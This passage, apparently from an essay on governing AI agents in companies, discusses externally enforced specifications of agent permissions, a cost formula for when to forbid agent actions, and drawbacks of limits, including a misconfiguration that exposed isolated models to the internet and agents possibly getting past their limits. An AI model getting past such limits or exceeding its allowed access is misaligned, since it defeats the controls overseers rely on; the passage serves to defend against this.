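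*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes putting such limits in a specification that lists which tools and data an agent may use and where it must wait for a person. Software outside the agent enforces the specification, so safety doesn't depend on the agent restraining itself. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of the main parts, but a company would still have to decide what the specification should allow.

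Sometimes the company should forbid an action altogether. Let *v* be what it gains when an agent makes a change instead of an engineer, after allowing for the engineer's own mistakes. Even with review, the agent isn't worth using if

*v* < *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) + *c*

For an unrestricted infrastructure change, the remaining expected loss is $10 and the review costs $30, so the right-hand side is $40. If the agent saves less than $40 of an engineer's time, the engineer should make the change instead. Prohibition is also better when one error would be ruinous and nobody can estimate *p*, because no feasible amount of review would show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

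Limits have drawbacks too. An agent that lacks access to a system can't repair it in an emergency, and staff who find the restrictions inconvenient may remove them. Limits can also fail without anyone noticing, as when a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's supposedly isolated models to the internet. The company should therefore regularly test whether its agents can get past their limits, and base *L* on what they could reach if they did.
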